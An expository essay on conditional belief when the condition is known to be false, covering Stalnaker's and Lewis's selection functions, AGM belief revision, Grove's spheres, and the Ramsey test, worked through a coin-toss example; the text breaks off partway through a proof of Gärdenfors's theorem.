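# Selection functions and conditional belief when the condition is known to be false

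## Belief, knowledge and supposing what you know to be false

Conditional belief is what someone believes under a supposition. Logicians and game theorists have good models of it for suppositions that the believer thinks might be true, but the usual models break down when she knows the supposition is false. People often reason from suppositions they know to be false, as in "if I had caught the earlier train" or "if she had moved her bishop". One way to repair the models is to use a selection function, a rule that takes a situation and a supposition and returns the situation or situations to consult when reasoning under that supposition. Selection functions come from the logic of conditionals ("if" sentences). Bozdag and Roy (2025), in *Common Knowledge, Sailboats, and Publicity*, describe them as also standard in game theory and in belief revision, the theory of how a body of beliefs should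 change to accommodate a proposition that may contradict it.

Bob tosses a coin and Ann sees it land heads. She believes, without being certain, that Bob had bet $10 on tails, so she also believes that he would have won $10 if the coin had landed tails. This conditional belief is sensible even though she knows that the coin did not land tails.

### The coin model

A state, which philosophers also call a possible world, is a description of how things might be that is complete in the respects that matter. Here only the coin and the bet matter, so there are four states. The actual one is h1.

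| State | Coin | Did Bob bet $10 on tails? | Bob's result | Ann's information cell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h1 (actual) | heads | yes | loses $10 | {h1, h2} |
| h2 | heads | no | nothing | {h1, h2} |
| t1 | tails | yes | wins $10 | {t1, t2} |
| t2 | tails | no | nothing | {t1, t2} |

A proposition is the set of states at which a sentence is true. "The coin landed heads" is {h1, h2}, "Bob bet" is {h1, t1}, and "Bob won $10" is {t1}. The four states give sixteen propositions, and anything Ann can believe or suppose about the toss and the bet is one of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015) acknowledges that this way of treating belief has critics. One drawback is that two sentences true at exactly the same states count as the same belief, even if they are worded differently.

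An information cell is the set of states that an agent's information does not rule out at a given state. At h1 and h2, Ann has seen heads but not whether Bob placed a bet, so her cell is {h1, h2}. At t1 and t2 she has seen tails instead, so her cell is {t1, t2}.

Ann knows a proposition when it is true at every state in her cell. At h1, she knows that the coin landed heads. She also knows that Bob has not won $10, since t1 lies outside her cell. Bob did bet, but she does not know it, because at h2 he did not. Such knowledge is irrevocable because the known proposition is true throughout the cell, so no supposition inside the cell can overturn it. In everyday talk, knowing rarely requires this much, and some logicians work with a defeasible kind of knowledge that a person could lose on supposing a falsehood. Game theorists do use the strong kind. The encyclopedia entry calls it hard information,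 which is always true, fully open to introspection and immune to revision, and gives as an example a player's knowledge of the strategy she has just chosen.

Information alone does not favour h1 over h2, so a model of belief also needs a plausibility order, which ranks states by how readily an agent would believe them. For Ann, h1 is more plausible than h2, and t1 is more plausible than t2. She believes whatever holds at the most plausible state or states in her cell. At h1 the most plausible state is h1, so she believes that Bob bet and has lost $10, and she is right. At h2 she would believe the same thing and be wrong, which could not happen if she knew it.

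Ann's order does not compare any heads state with any tails state. Bozdag and Roy derive the cells from the plausibility order: two states are in the same cell exactly when the agent ranks one of them at least as high as the other. If Ann ranked t1 below h2, however far below, her information would leave tails possible, and she would no longer know that the coin landed heads.

### Open, believed false, known false

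Ann believes a proposition given a condition if, among the states in her cell where the condition is true, the proposition holds at all the most plausible ones. Plain belief is the special case in which the condition is trivially true, and *Bisimulation and expressivity for conditional belief, degrees of belief, and safe belief* (2015) defines it that way. How well this rule for conditional belief works depends on whether the condition is consistent with what Ann already believes and knows.

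A condition is open for Ann if it holds at one or more of the states she finds most plausible. If she had no view about the bet, h1 and h2 would be equally plausible to her. On the condition that Bob bet, she would drop h2 and believe that he has lost $10. On the condition that he did not, she would drop h1 and believe that he has lost nothing, and in neither case would she have to give up a belief.

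Ann believes a condition is false if it fails at all the states she finds most plausible but holds at some other state in her cell. In the original story, "Bob did not bet" is such a condition. Supposing it removes h1, the state Ann takes to be actual, and leaves h2. Under this supposition she believes that Bob lost nothing and still believes that the coin landed heads. She has to give up a belief, and her plausibility order determines what she believes instead.

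Logicians want an order on worlds so that they can determine what someone would believe on learning that a current belief is false. Stalnaker's *Knowledge, Belief and Counterfactual Reasoning in Games* (1996) gives an example with three worlds, x, y and z, that a player cannot tell apart. The player believes that x is the actual one. If he learned that it is y or z, his belief in x would not determine which of the two he would then believe to be actual. He would believe it is y because he already ranked y above z. The ranking therefore matters among the worlds that his present beliefs exclude.

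All this assumes that people can believe things they do not know. Many models in game theory instead treat belief and knowledge as the same, in effect making every state in a cell equally plausible. Stalnaker objects that such players would have to be Cartesian sceptics, with no firm beliefs except about necessary truths and their own states of mind, and would have nothing to revise. In the coin model, every condition would be either left open by Ann's beliefs or excluded by her information, so she could never believe a condition false without knowing it to be false.

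The remaining case is a condition known to be false, which holds nowhere in the agent's cell. "The coin landed tails" is {t1, t2} and Ann's cell is {h1, h2}, so the two sets have no state in common. Once Ann discards the states at which the condition fails, she has none left to rank, and the rule becomes vacuous. On the rule, she believes, conditional on tails, both that Bob won $10 and that he did not. Bozdag and Roy remark that the standard account is "not well suited" to such conditions. Friedman and Halpern, in *Modeling Belief in Dynamic Systems, Part I*, trace the limit to the requirement that an agent compare only states she considers possible. They adopt this requirement for belief, where it makes sense, but warn that it is inappropriate for counterfactuals. For example, someone who knows that a match is dry can still have a good view about what would happen if it were wet.

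### Supposing that it is so and supposing that it had been so

Some of the trouble comes from an ambiguity in "on the condition that the coin landed tails". Ann might suppose that the coin did land tails, in which case she has to account for what she saw: "If it landed tails, I misread it." Or she might suppose that it had landed tails, contrary to fact, and work out the consequences: "If it had landed tails, Bob would have won $10." Grammarians call the first sentence an indicative conditional and the second a subjunctive one, which philosophers mostly call a counterfactual.

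The philosopher Ernest Adams made the contrast famous in 1970, and the usual example is the assassination of President Kennedy. "If Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, someone else did" is plainly right, since somebody killed him. "If Oswald hadn't killed Kennedy, someone else would have" is wrong, at least for anyone who thinks Oswald acted alone. The two sentences seem to share a supposition and a conclusion, and differ only in mood.

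Adams's own examples were not quite these, and accounts of them differ. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Counterfactuals*, they concerned whether Kennedy would be alive today, while Rott (2016), in *»If Oswald had not killed Kennedy«*, reports a pair about no one else having shot him in Dallas. On both accounts, Adams found the subjunctive justified and the indicative unjustified. He did not call them true and false, because he denied that conditionals are either.

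Usage gives some support to pairing indicatives with open conditions and subjunctives with false ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) points out that a speaker who has just said that a man never danced cannot comfortably go on "If he danced, …", but can go on "If he had danced, …". Rott adds a refinement that bears on Ann's case. The indicative about Oswald is acceptable after "I believe that Oswald killed Kennedy" but bad English after "I know that Oswald killed Kennedy". If Rott's judgment is right, a speaker can use the indicative with a condition she believes false, but not with one she claims to know is false.

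Still, the condition of a subjunctive conditional need not be known to be false, and an indicative conditional can have a condition that is. A doctor trying to persuade people that Jones took arsenic may say, in the subjunctive, that if Jones had taken arsenic he would have shown exactly the symptoms he is showing now.

In *Moody conditionals*, Rott borrows an example of the opposite direction from Tor Sandqvist. A switch has three positions, left, centre and right. Someone tells you that it is not on the right, so you accept that if it is not in the centre, it is on the left. You then see that it is not on the left, and conclude that it is in the centre. But you would give up your informant's report before you gave up what you saw, so you also accept the indicative "if it is not in the centre, it is on the right", even though you believe its condition is false. You have no reason to accept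 the matching subjunctive, that the switch would be on the right if it were not in the centre.

Switching from the indicative to the subjunctive when the condition turns out false does not work either. In an example Rott takes from Sven Ove Hansson, a town has exactly two snack bars. On the road into town you meet a man eating a hamburger, and you conclude that if bar A is closed, bar B is open. When you arrive, you see that A is open. You have no reason to say that if A were closed, B would be open, because the hamburger was evidence only that at least one bar was open that evening, and the owners may well set their hours independently.

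According to Rott, the two kinds of supposing differ in how they treat time. To evaluate a subjunctive, we go back to the time of the supposed event, adjust the past just enough to allow the event, and then let everything afterwards change as the laws of nature or the most plausible course of events require. To evaluate an indicative, we adjust the past in the same way but keep the later facts for which we have good evidence.

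Say that Ann also saw Bob hand over $10 after the toss. If the coin landed tails, then Bob paid up on a bet that he had won. If it had landed tails, he would not have paid. The payment stays fixed under the indicative but not under the subjunctive. The bet stays fixed under the subjunctive because it came before the toss, and that is why Ann's original answer sounds right. She has little use for the indicative anyway, since she knows how the coin landed. She has a counterfactual belief, a belief about what would be the case if a condition that she takes to be false were true.

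Players in a game need such beliefs. A player who has settled on a move knows that she will not make any other, but to judge her choice she must ask what payoff each alternative would have given her. The answer usually depends on what her opponents would have believed and done in reply, so she must also reason about their beliefs under a condition she knows to be false.

Ann's belief about what Bob would have won depends on which tails state is selected from h1. She believes that he would have won $10 if it is t1 and nothing if it is t2. Her cells do not determine which one is selected. Her order ranks t1 above t2, but that ranking describes what she would believe if she had watched the coin land tails, and it need not match what she believes now about what would have happened had it landed tails.

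The two differ if we change the story so that Bob looks glum after the toss at all four states, because of a toothache that Ann knows nothing about. If the coin shows heads, his glumness suggests that he lost a bet, so h1 still ranks above h2. If it shows tails, his glumness suggests that he had no bet to win, so t2 now ranks above t1. Ann, who saw heads, still believes that Bob had bet on tails and would have won if tails had come up, even though she ranks t2 above t1. This leaves open what determines belief on a condition that the agent's own information excludes.

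## Selection functions in the logic of conditionals

Selection functions were introduced into the logic of conditionals to explain what makes a sentence like "if the coin had landed tails, Bob would have won $10" true. Stalnaker (1968), in *A Theory of Conditionals*, approached this question through belief, by asking how a person decides whether to accept a conditional. His example, an item from a true-or-false opinion survey, is the statement that the United States will use nuclear weapons if China enters the Vietnam War.

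He rejects two familiar answers. The first makes a conditional true whenever its condition is false or its consequent (the part after "then") is true. Anyone sure that China will stay out would then have to mark the statement true, but being sure of that is no reason to do so. According to the second, a conditional asserts a logical or causal connection. But someone who thinks that the United States will use nuclear weapons whatever China does would mark the statement true without seeing any connection.

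Stalnaker's own answer extends a suggestion by the philosopher Frank Ramsey. To evaluate a conditional, a person hypothetically adds the condition to their beliefs, makes whatever adjustments are needed to keep them consistent, and checks whether the consequent then holds. Ramsey's suggestion covered only people with no opinion about the condition. Stalnaker added the adjustments so that the test also covers conditions a person believes or knows to be false.

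The result of this test depends on who applies it, but the truth of a conditional should not depend on the person considering it. Stalnaker therefore replaced the stock of hypothetical beliefs with a state at which the condition is true and which otherwise differs as little as possible from the actual state. For a state s and a condition A, the selection function f picks out this state, written f(s, A). The conditional "if A, B" is true at s exactly when B is true at f(s, A).

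In the coin model, let T = {t1, t2} be the proposition that the coin landed tails. If f selects the state where the coin is different but the bet is the same, then f(h1, T) = t1 and f(h2, T) = t2. "If the coin had landed tails, Bob would have won $10" is therefore true at h1, where he bet, and false at h2, where he did not. Neither truth value depends on Ann's information cell or her plausibility order.

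### Four requirements on the selection

Stalnaker puts four requirements on f. One of them involves the absurd state, λ, an artificial state at which every sentence is true, including contradictions. In the table, H is "the coin landed heads", or {h1, h2}.

| Requirement | In symbols | A selection it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Success | A is true at f(s, A) | f(h1, T) = h2 |
| Absurdity | f(s, A) = λ only if A is true at no state possible relative to s | f(h1, T) = λ |
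| Centering | if A is true at s, then f(s, A) = s | f(h1, H) = h2 |
| Agreement | if B is true at f(s, A) and A is true at f(s, B), then f(s, A) = f(s, B) | f(h1, T) = t1 together with f(h1, {h2, t1, t2}) = t2 |

Success guarantees that "if snow is white, snow is white" is true. Absurdity prevents a consistent supposition from leading to a contradiction. Centering reflects the idea that no state resembles s as closely as s itself. It also gives a conditional with a true condition the same truth value as its consequent.

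The larger condition, {h2, t1, t2}, is "the coin landed tails or Bob did not bet". Since t1 and t2 satisfy both this condition and T, Agreement rules out selecting t1 for one condition and t2 for the other. It allows selecting h2 for the larger condition, because h2 does not satisfy T. Centering and Agreement together make f behave as if it ranked the states relative to s, with s first, and returned the highest-ranked state at which the condition is true.

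### Impossible conditions and known falsehoods

"Bob bet and did not bet" is true at no state in the coin model. Stalnaker's f must still return something, so it returns λ, where every sentence is true. Both "if Bob had bet and not bet, he would have won" and "if Bob had bet and not bet, he would not have won" are therefore true. Ann's beliefs on the condition of tails were vacuous in the same way because tails is true nowhere in her cell. Stalnaker's conditional, by contrast, is vacuous only when the condition is true at no possible state. Since f selects from all the possible states, including t1 and t2, a conditional about tails is not vacuous even when the coin landed heads and Ann knows it.

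This works only if "possible" covers more than Ann's information allows. Mandelkern (2018), in *The case of the missing 'If'*, shows that the Absurdity requirement, as Stalnaker wrote it, does not keep f within the possible states. Take two ordinary states, a and b, each possible only relative to itself, and let A be true at a and false at b. The four requirements allow f to select b when someone at a supposes that A is false. Stalnaker also defines "necessarily A" as "if not A, then A". If f selects b, then by that definition A is not necessary at a, even though it is true at every state possible relative to a. Mandelkern fixes this by replacing "only if" with "if and only if", which agrees with the formal version Stalnaker published with Richmond Thomason in 1970.

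With that repair, f selects a possible state whenever the condition is true at one. If a modeller counts only the states in Ann's cell as possible at h1, then T is true at none of them, f(h1, T) has to be λ, and the vacuity returns. A selection function avoids the problem only when it can select states that the agent's information excludes.

### One closest state or several

In 1973 the philosopher David Lewis proposed a theory that allows several states to be equally close. The selection function then returns a set of states, as in Bonanno's *Counterfactuals and the Prisoner's Dilemma*. "If A, B" is true at s when B is true at every state in f(s, A). The empty set replaces λ.

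Success now requires that f(s, A) be a subset of A, and centering requires that f(s, A) = {s} whenever A is true at s. Some philosophers prefer weak centering, which requires only that s be among the selected states. The two differ at h1, where Bob bet and the coin landed heads. Centering makes "if Bob had bet, the coin would have landed heads" true there because both things happened. Weak centering allows f to select t1 as well as h1, and the conditional is then false. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Constraints on Similarity*, weak centering is still enough to infer "B" from "if A, B" and "A".

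Stalnaker and Lewis disagree about uniqueness, the assumption that there is never more than one closest state. The standard test case concerns two composers, the Frenchman Bizet and the Italian Verdi. Shaffer (2016), in *What If Bizet and Verdi Had Been Compatriots?*, traces it to a pair of sentences in a 1950 book by W. V. O. Quine:

- If Bizet and Verdi had been compatriots, Bizet would have been Italian.
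- If Bizet and Verdi had been compatriots, Verdi would have been French.

A state where Bizet and Verdi are both Italian seems exactly as close to the actual one as a state where both are French, but uniqueness requires the selection function f to pick out one of them. Stalnaker replies that ordinary usage does not settle which selection function is in play, just as it does not settle whether a borderline patch of colour is red. He uses Bas van Fraassen's method of supervaluation, which counts a sentence true if it is true under every acceptable way of settling the matter, false if it is false under all of them, and indeterminate otherwise.

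| Had they been compatriots, … | f selects "both Italian" | f selects "both French" | Stalnaker's verdict | Lewis's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bizet would have been Italian | true | false | indeterminate | false |
| Verdi would have been French | false | true | indeterminate | false |
| they would both have been Italian or both French | true | true | true | true |
| "Bizet would have been Italian" or "Bizet would not have been Italian" | true | true | true | false |

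The last row is an instance of conditional excluded middle, the principle that either "if A, B" or "if A, not B" is true. The principle follows from uniqueness, because B is either true or false at the single selected state.

The way people deny conditionals supports the principle, because they negate the consequent and keep the condition. Stalnaker observes that to contradict "If Kennedy were alive today, we wouldn't be in this Vietnam mess", a speaker says that if Kennedy were alive today, we *would* be in it. Denying both "Bizet would have been Italian" and "Bizet would not have been Italian" under the same supposition sounds contradictory, and *Talking about worlds* notes that even Lewis conceded this.

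Conditionals with "might" are harder for Stalnaker to explain than for Lewis. "If Matt flipped the coin, it might have landed heads" does not imply that it landed heads if he flipped it. Lewis can explain this by reading "might" as "at some selected state" and "would" as "at every selected state". Stalnaker selects only one state, which would make the two readings equivalent. He instead applies "might" to the whole conditional, so "If John had been invited, he might have come" means "It might be that if John had been invited, he would have come". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that neither treatment handles sentences in which "would" and "might" share one condition, such as "If John had come, he would have had a drink and might have liked it".

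Shaffer suggests explaining the Bizet case in terms of belief rather than truth. If we add "they were compatriots" to our beliefs, we can conclude that Bizet was Italian or that Verdi was French, and either conclusion takes the same amount of adjustment. Concluding that Bizet was Dutch would take more. This would explain, without making the truth values of Quine's sentences vague, why people cannot choose between them.

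Todd, Rabern and Schwarz say in *Illusions of Commutativity* that conditional excluded middle has lately gained support from linguistic evidence, which they re-examine. The principle may also have unwelcome consequences. *Consequences of conditional excluded middle* derives from it that physicalism is false and that no two things can share all their qualitative properties, and accepts both conclusions.

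### Whether there is a closest state

Lewis also rejected the limit assumption, that if a condition is possible, some state where it is true is at least as close as any other such state. Suppose a printed line is one inch long, and the condition is that it is longer than an inch. For every state where the line is longer, there is a closer state where it is longer by half as much. No such state is closest, so a function that returns the closest states returns none, and every conditional with this condition is vacuously true. Lewis avoided this by defining "if A, B" without closest states, as true at s when some state with both A and B is closer to s than any state with A and not B.

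Stalnaker replies that context sets a threshold below which differences stop mattering, perhaps a millimetre in this case. In *Similarity accounts of counterfactuals*, Hájek argues that the example damages Lewis more than Stalnaker. Suppose a man is shorter than seven feet, and states are ranked by how close his height in them is to his actual height. By Lewis's definition, if he were over seven feet tall, he would be less than an inch over, less than half an inch over, less than a third of an inch over, and so on. Together, these consequents require him to be over seven feet tall by less than every fraction of an inch, which is impossible for any real number. Hájek concludes that Lewis should have kept the limit assumption.

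In a finite model the question does not arise, because any ranking of finitely many states has a top. Lewis (1981) temporarily assumes finitely many worlds in *Ordering Semantics* to state the competing theories simply. A ranking then yields a selection function that returns the top states in each condition. Conversely, one can often recover the ranking from a selection function f by applying f to pairs of states and seeing which states it leaves out. *The Logic of Conditionals*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains that this works only for selection functions that meet certain constraints, so selection functions are the more general tool.

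### Inferences that fail

If B is true in every state where A is true, then B is also true in every state where both A and C are true. But adding a condition to the antecedent of a true conditional can make it false. For example, "if this match were struck, it would light" can be true when "if this match were soaked and then struck, it would light" is false. A model with three states is enough to show how this happens.

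| State | Match | Struck? | Lights? | Rank from n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| n (actual) | dry | no | no | 1 |
| d | dry | yes | yes | 2 |
| w | soaked | yes | no | 3 |

Let f(n, A) be the highest-ranked state at which A is true. "The match is struck" is true at d and w, and f selects d, where the match lights. "The match is soaked and struck" is true only at w, so f selects w, where the match does not light. The inference called strengthening the antecedent (the condition of a conditional) is invalid because adding to the condition can change which state f selects.

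Transitivity, the inference from "if A, B" and "if B, C" to "if A, C", also fails in this model. If the match were soaked and struck, it would be struck, and if it were struck, it would light, but it would not light if it were soaked and struck. Stalnaker gives a more natural example about J. Edgar Hoover, the head of the FBI. If Hoover had been born a Russian, he would be a communist, and if he were a communist, he would be a traitor. It does not follow that if he had been born a Russian, he would be a traitor, because the second premise is about an American Hoover who has become a communist.

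Contraposition, the inference from "if A, B" to "if not B, not A", also fails. In another of Stalnaker's examples, someone thinks North Vietnam will hold out for a complete American withdrawal, so she accepts that if the United States stops bombing, North Vietnam will still refuse to talk. She would reject the claim that if North Vietnam does talk, the United States will not have stopped bombing, because she thinks North Vietnam will talk only if the United States stops bombing and does much else.

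Philosophers often take these results to support basing conditionals on similarity. Hájek replies that the results do not depend on similarity, because all three inferences would still fail if f selected the largest states, the smelliest, or even those least like the actual one. They fail because f selects only the top-ranked states, whatever the ranking, so their failure is no evidence about which ranking is right.

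### What makes a state closest

Bonanno illustrates the difficulty with a comic strip. A boy wants to do what his friends are doing, and his father asks, "If all your friends jumped off a bridge, would you jump too?" The boy says he probably would, and asks whether it is more likely that all his friends, many of them level-headed and afraid of heights, went crazy at the same moment or that the bridge was on fire.

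The father supposes that the friends jump because they have lost their good sense, while the son supposes that they are still sensible and jump because something is wrong with the bridge. Let n be the actual state, where nobody jumps. At m the friends jump irrationally and the boy stays put, and at b the bridge is burning and everyone jumps, including the boy. Father and son can both rank n first and disagree only about whether m or b comes next. Both rankings satisfy all of Stalnaker's requirements, so the logic doesn't determine who is right. Part of the disagreement may be about the kind of supposition. The boy reasons as if he had learned that his friends jumped and had to explain it, which is closer to indicative supposition.

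Everyday resemblance does not settle such cases either. Kit Fine objected in 1975 that "if Nixon had pressed the button there would have been a nuclear holocaust" may well be true, even though a state where the button fails and life goes on is far more like the actual one than a state with a nuclear war. Lewis responded in 1979 by ranking the criteria for closeness. The most important is to avoid large and widespread violations of the laws of nature. The second is to maximize the region that matches actual history perfectly, and the third is to avoid small violations of law. Approximate similarity in particular facts counts for little or nothing.

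Hájek argues that Lewis's list of priorities favors late departures from history too strongly. Suppose he did not click his fingers at any time last year. A later click would leave more of actual history intact, so Lewis's second priority implies that if he had clicked his fingers last year, he would have done it at midnight on New Year's Eve. Hájek would replace closeness with chances conditional on the supposition.

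Stalnaker had already answered the general complaint by separating the question of which inferences are valid from the question of which selection function applies. His requirements answer the first, and he did not expect any such list to answer the second. Context selects the function, just as it determines whom "everyone" covers in "everyone has arrived". "If" keeps one meaning, and f varies from one conversation to another. Hájek accepts that this is enough for a logic but denies that it is enough for a theory of which counterfactuals are true, because one cannot predict particular cases from an unspecified ranking.

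That criticism has less force when a selection function is part of a model. Bonanno compares the selection function to the part of a model that represents a player's beliefs, which in general does not restrict what she believes. The selection function likewise leaves the modeller free to decide which states count as closest. The logic allows the modeller to set f(h1, T) = t2, so that Bob would have won nothing if the coin had landed tails. The reason to choose t1 instead is that Bob placed his bet before the toss.

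## Selection functions in the theory of belief revision

The leading theory of belief revision also uses a selection function, but its function chooses among sets of beliefs, while Stalnaker's chooses among states. The theory is called AGM after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who published it in 1985. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision*, Alchourrón and Makinson came to it from work on changes in legal codes, and Gärdenfors from work on conditionals.

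AGM represents a person's beliefs as a belief set, K, which contains every sentence that follows logically from its members. No one believes all the consequences of their beliefs, so the philosopher Isaac Levi reads K as what a person is committed to believing. K can change in three ways:

- Expansion, K + p, adds a sentence p and everything that follows from K and p together. It removes nothing, so if p contradicts K the result is inconsistent and contains every sentence.
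- Contraction, K ÷ p, removes p, along with enough other beliefs that p no longer follows.
- Revision, K * p, adds p and removes whatever stands in the way of a consistent result.

Eight postulates govern revision.

| Postulate | In plain words |
|---|---|
| Closure | The new beliefs include all their own consequences. |
| Success | The new beliefs include p. |
| Inclusion | Every new belief follows from the old beliefs together with p. |
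| Vacuity | If p does not contradict the old beliefs, revision is just expansion. |
| Consistency | If p is consistent, so are the new beliefs. |
| Extensionality | Logically equivalent sentences lead to the same revision. |
| Superexpansion | Revising by "p and q" yields nothing beyond what follows from revising by p and then adding q. |
| Subexpansion | If revising by p leaves q open, revising by "p and q" yields everything that follows from revising by p and then adding q. |

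### Choosing which beliefs to keep

Suppose someone believes that a switch is up (p) and that if the switch is up, the lamp is lit (if p then q). She therefore also believes that the lamp is lit (q). Then she sees that the lamp is dark. She has to give up p or the conditional, and the postulates allow either.

The "if" here is the material conditional, which is false only when p is true and q is false. Stalnaker rejected it as an account of "if" in everyday speech.

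AGM revision by not-q first contracts K by q, so that the remaining beliefs don't contradict not-q, and then expands the result by not-q. This is the Levi identity, K * not-q = (K ÷ q) + not-q.

For the contraction, AGM uses the remainders of K, which are the subsets that do not imply q but would if any other member of K were added. K has eight sentences about the switch and the lamp, up to logical equivalence, and two remainders.

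| Sentence in K | In remainder 1? | In remainder 2? |
|---|---|---|
| p and q | no | no |
| p | yes | no |
| q | no | no |
| p or q | yes | no |
| if p then q | no | yes |
| p if and only if q | no | yes |
| if q then p | yes | yes |
| p or not p | yes | yes |

A selection function γ picks the remainder or remainders most worth keeping. The contracted belief set consists of the sentences that all the chosen remainders share. Logicians call this partial meet contraction, where "meet" means intersection.

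| γ selects | What K ÷ q keeps | What she believes after revising by not-q |
|---|---|---|
| remainder 1 | p and its consequences | The switch is up and the lamp is dark. |
| remainder 2 | "p if and only if q" and its consequences | The switch is down and the lamp is dark. |
| both | "if q then p" and its consequences | The lamp is dark. She has no view about the switch. |

Gärdenfors suggested giving up the beliefs with the least explanatory power first, and so keeping laws rather than single facts. If she regards the conditional as a rule about how the lamp works, she should keep remainder 2 and conclude that the switch is down.

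The belief set K alone does not determine the selection function γ. The encyclopedia entry describes two people who both believe that the Liberal Party will support a steel subsidy and that Ms. Smith, a Liberal MP, will vote for it. One holds the two beliefs separately, while the other holds that Smith will vote for the subsidy if and only if her party supports it. When both learn that the party will not support it, the first still expects Smith to vote for it and the second does not. In AGM, they have the same belief set but different selection functions.

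Both remainders contain "if q then p", although the woman never considered whether a lit lamp means a raised switch. The sentence is in K only because p implies it. Sentences like this one ensure that contraction satisfies Recovery, the most disputed AGM postulate for contraction. Under Recovery, someone who removes a belief and then adds it back regains everything she lost.

In the standard counterexample to Recovery, a reader learns from a book that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter. She finds out that the book is a novel and gives up even the belief that Cleopatra had a child. A reliable source then tells her that Cleopatra did have a child. Recovery requires her to believe again that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter. Revision avoids this problem because "if q then p" follows from not-q and so adds nothing once she has accepted not-q.

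### Revision as a move to the nearest states

Stalnaker's selection function f takes a state and a condition and returns a state, while AGM's γ takes the remainders of a belief set K and returns some of them. The state f selects can vary with the actual state even if nobody's beliefs do. In the coin model, f(h1, T) = t1 and f(h2, T) = t2, though Ann believes the same things at h1 and h2. The remainders γ selects depend only on K and the sentence to remove.

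We can see the connection between them by replacing K with the set of states at which all of K is true. For the lamp, this set contains only the state where the switch is up and the lamp is lit. Giving up beliefs adds states to the set. Remainder 1 adds the state where the switch is up and the lamp is dark, and remainder 2 adds the one where the switch is down and the lamp is dark. Each remainder of K by q adds exactly one state at which q is false, so choosing remainders amounts to choosing states at which q is false.

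Grimaldi, Martinez and Rodriguez (2026), in *An Abstract Worlds Semantic Framework for Belief Change Operators*, work with states from the start. Their world-selection function takes a proposition to give up and the states that fit a person's beliefs, and returns states outside both. Contraction adds these to the original states, and the Levi identity becomes an intersection of sets.

Thinking in terms of states also shows why γ should usually pick more than one remainder but not all of them. If γ always picked one, revising by a sentence that contradicts K would leave a single state, which settles every question. On noticing that the lamp was dark, the woman would form an opinion about what Caesar ate on his last morning. If γ always picked all of them, every state where the lamp is dark would remain, and she would lose even her belief about her own name.

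Grove (1988), in *Two modellings for theory change*, made the choice more orderly by surrounding the states that fit K with spheres, sets of states each of which contains the one before. Revising by p selects all the p-states in the smallest sphere that contains any. Lewis had used spheres centred on a single state for counterfactuals, whereas Grove centred them on all the states a person considers compatible with her beliefs.

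Revision by spheres satisfies all eight postulates, and any revision that satisfies all eight comes from some system of spheres. Priest and Tanaka (1997), in *On an Error in Grove's Proof*, found a mistake in the proof of the first claim and gave two ways to repair it.

The spheres explain the last two postulates, which constrain how revisions by different sentences are related. Suppose the woman would conclude that the switch is up and the lamp dark if she learned that "the switch is up and the lamp is lit" is false. That state is then nearer than either state where the switch is down, so she must conclude the same thing on learning only that the lamp is dark. Stalnaker's Agreement requirement has a similar effect on f.

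Spheres amount to a ranking of states. In *AGM Belief Revision, Semantically*, Falakh, Rudolph and Sauerwald (2021) credit Hirofumi Katsuno and Alberto Mendelzon with the version computer scientists use, in which revising by p returns the best-ranked states where p is true. The paper extends this version to every logic with an ordinary notion of truth in a model. In some of these logics, particularly ones that cannot express "or", revisions can satisfy the postulates even though the underlying preference among states is not transitive.

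### Conditions known to be false

Grove's states are maximal consistent sets of sentences, so every consistent sentence is true in at least one of them. When the condition is consistent, there are therefore always states to select from, and the Consistency postulate guarantees that the revised beliefs are consistent.

Ann believes that the coin landed heads and that Bob bet on tails, and only h1 fits both beliefs. Let the spheres be {h1}, {h1, h2}, {h1, h2, t1} and the set of all four states. The smallest sphere with a tails state contains t1 but not t2, so when Ann revises by tails, she believes that Bob won $10. Under the standard rule for conditional belief, by contrast, she believed both that he won and that he did not.

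AGM achieves this by treating heads as one more belief that Ann can lose. She saw the coin land and is only guessing about the bet, but in the model the two beliefs differ only in how far out she must go to find a state where each is false. The postulates for contraction allow her to remove any sentence that is not a logical truth. AGM thus avoids vacuity by leaving out its cause, which is contingent facts that a person knows and cannot give up.

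Several later theories restore something like that category. Makinson's screened revision gives each person a set of core beliefs and rejects any input that contradicts them. Credibility-limited revision accepts only sentences listed as credible, and shielded contraction protects some beliefs from removal. If heads is a core belief of Ann's, revising by tails leaves her beliefs unchanged, so she believes, on the condition that the coin landed tails, that it landed heads. Rejecting the input is reasonable when it comes from a bad informant, but useless when it is a supposition.

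AGM's second limitation, which no choice of spheres removes, is that it models learning, so it applies to the indicative conditional about tails but not the counterfactual one. In the story about Bob's toothache, revising by tails rightly leads Ann to believe he had not bet, although she still thinks he would have won if tails had come up.

A related distinction is between learning about the world and learning that it has changed. Suppose someone knows that there is either a book or a magazine on a table, but not both. She should conclude that there is no magazine if she hears that there is a book, but not if she hears that somebody has since put a book there. Logicians call the second kind of belief change updating, and the AGM postulates do not describe it.

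### The Ramsey test and Gärdenfors's theorem

The theory of belief revision makes precise a suggestion of Ramsey's that was Stalnaker's starting point. According to the Ramsey test, a person accepts "if A, B" if and only if B is among her beliefs after she revises them by A. But Ramsey himself wrote in a 1929 footnote that the question of whether B if A means nothing to someone certain that A is false, except as a question about what follows from certain laws or hypotheses.

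Gärdenfors's *Belief revisions and the Ramsey test for conditionals* (1986) allows conditionals to belong to K and shows that the Ramsey test then conflicts with AGM. Lindström's *The Ramsey Test and the Indexicality of Conditionals* lays out the premises that lead to this conflict.

| Premise | Content |
|---|---|
| Ramsey test | "If A, B" is in K exactly when B is in K * A. |
| Success | A is in K * A. |
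| Consistency | If K and A are each consistent, so is K * A. |
| Preservation | If A is consistent with K, every belief in K is also in K * A. |
| Non-triviality | Some consistent belief set contains one sentence and leaves a second open, another contains the second and leaves the first open, and a third contains everything in both. |

Non-triviality looks harmless. Take someone with no opinion about the weather in Sweden, and let K1 be her beliefs after learning that it is raining in Uppsala, K2 her beliefs after learning instead that it is snowing in Lund, and K3 her beliefs after learning both. Let N be the sentence "it is not both raining in Uppsala and snowing in Lund". The premises then lead to a contradiction:

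1. Suppose B is in K1 * N. By the Ramsey test, "if N, B" is in K1. Everything in K1 is in K3, so "if N, B" is in K3, and by the Ramsey test again B is in K3 * N. So K3 * N contains everything in K1 * N, and for the same reason everything in K2 * N.
2. N is consistent with K1, so by Preservation K1 * N still contains the rain in Uppsala. Likewise, K2 * N still contains the snow in Lund.
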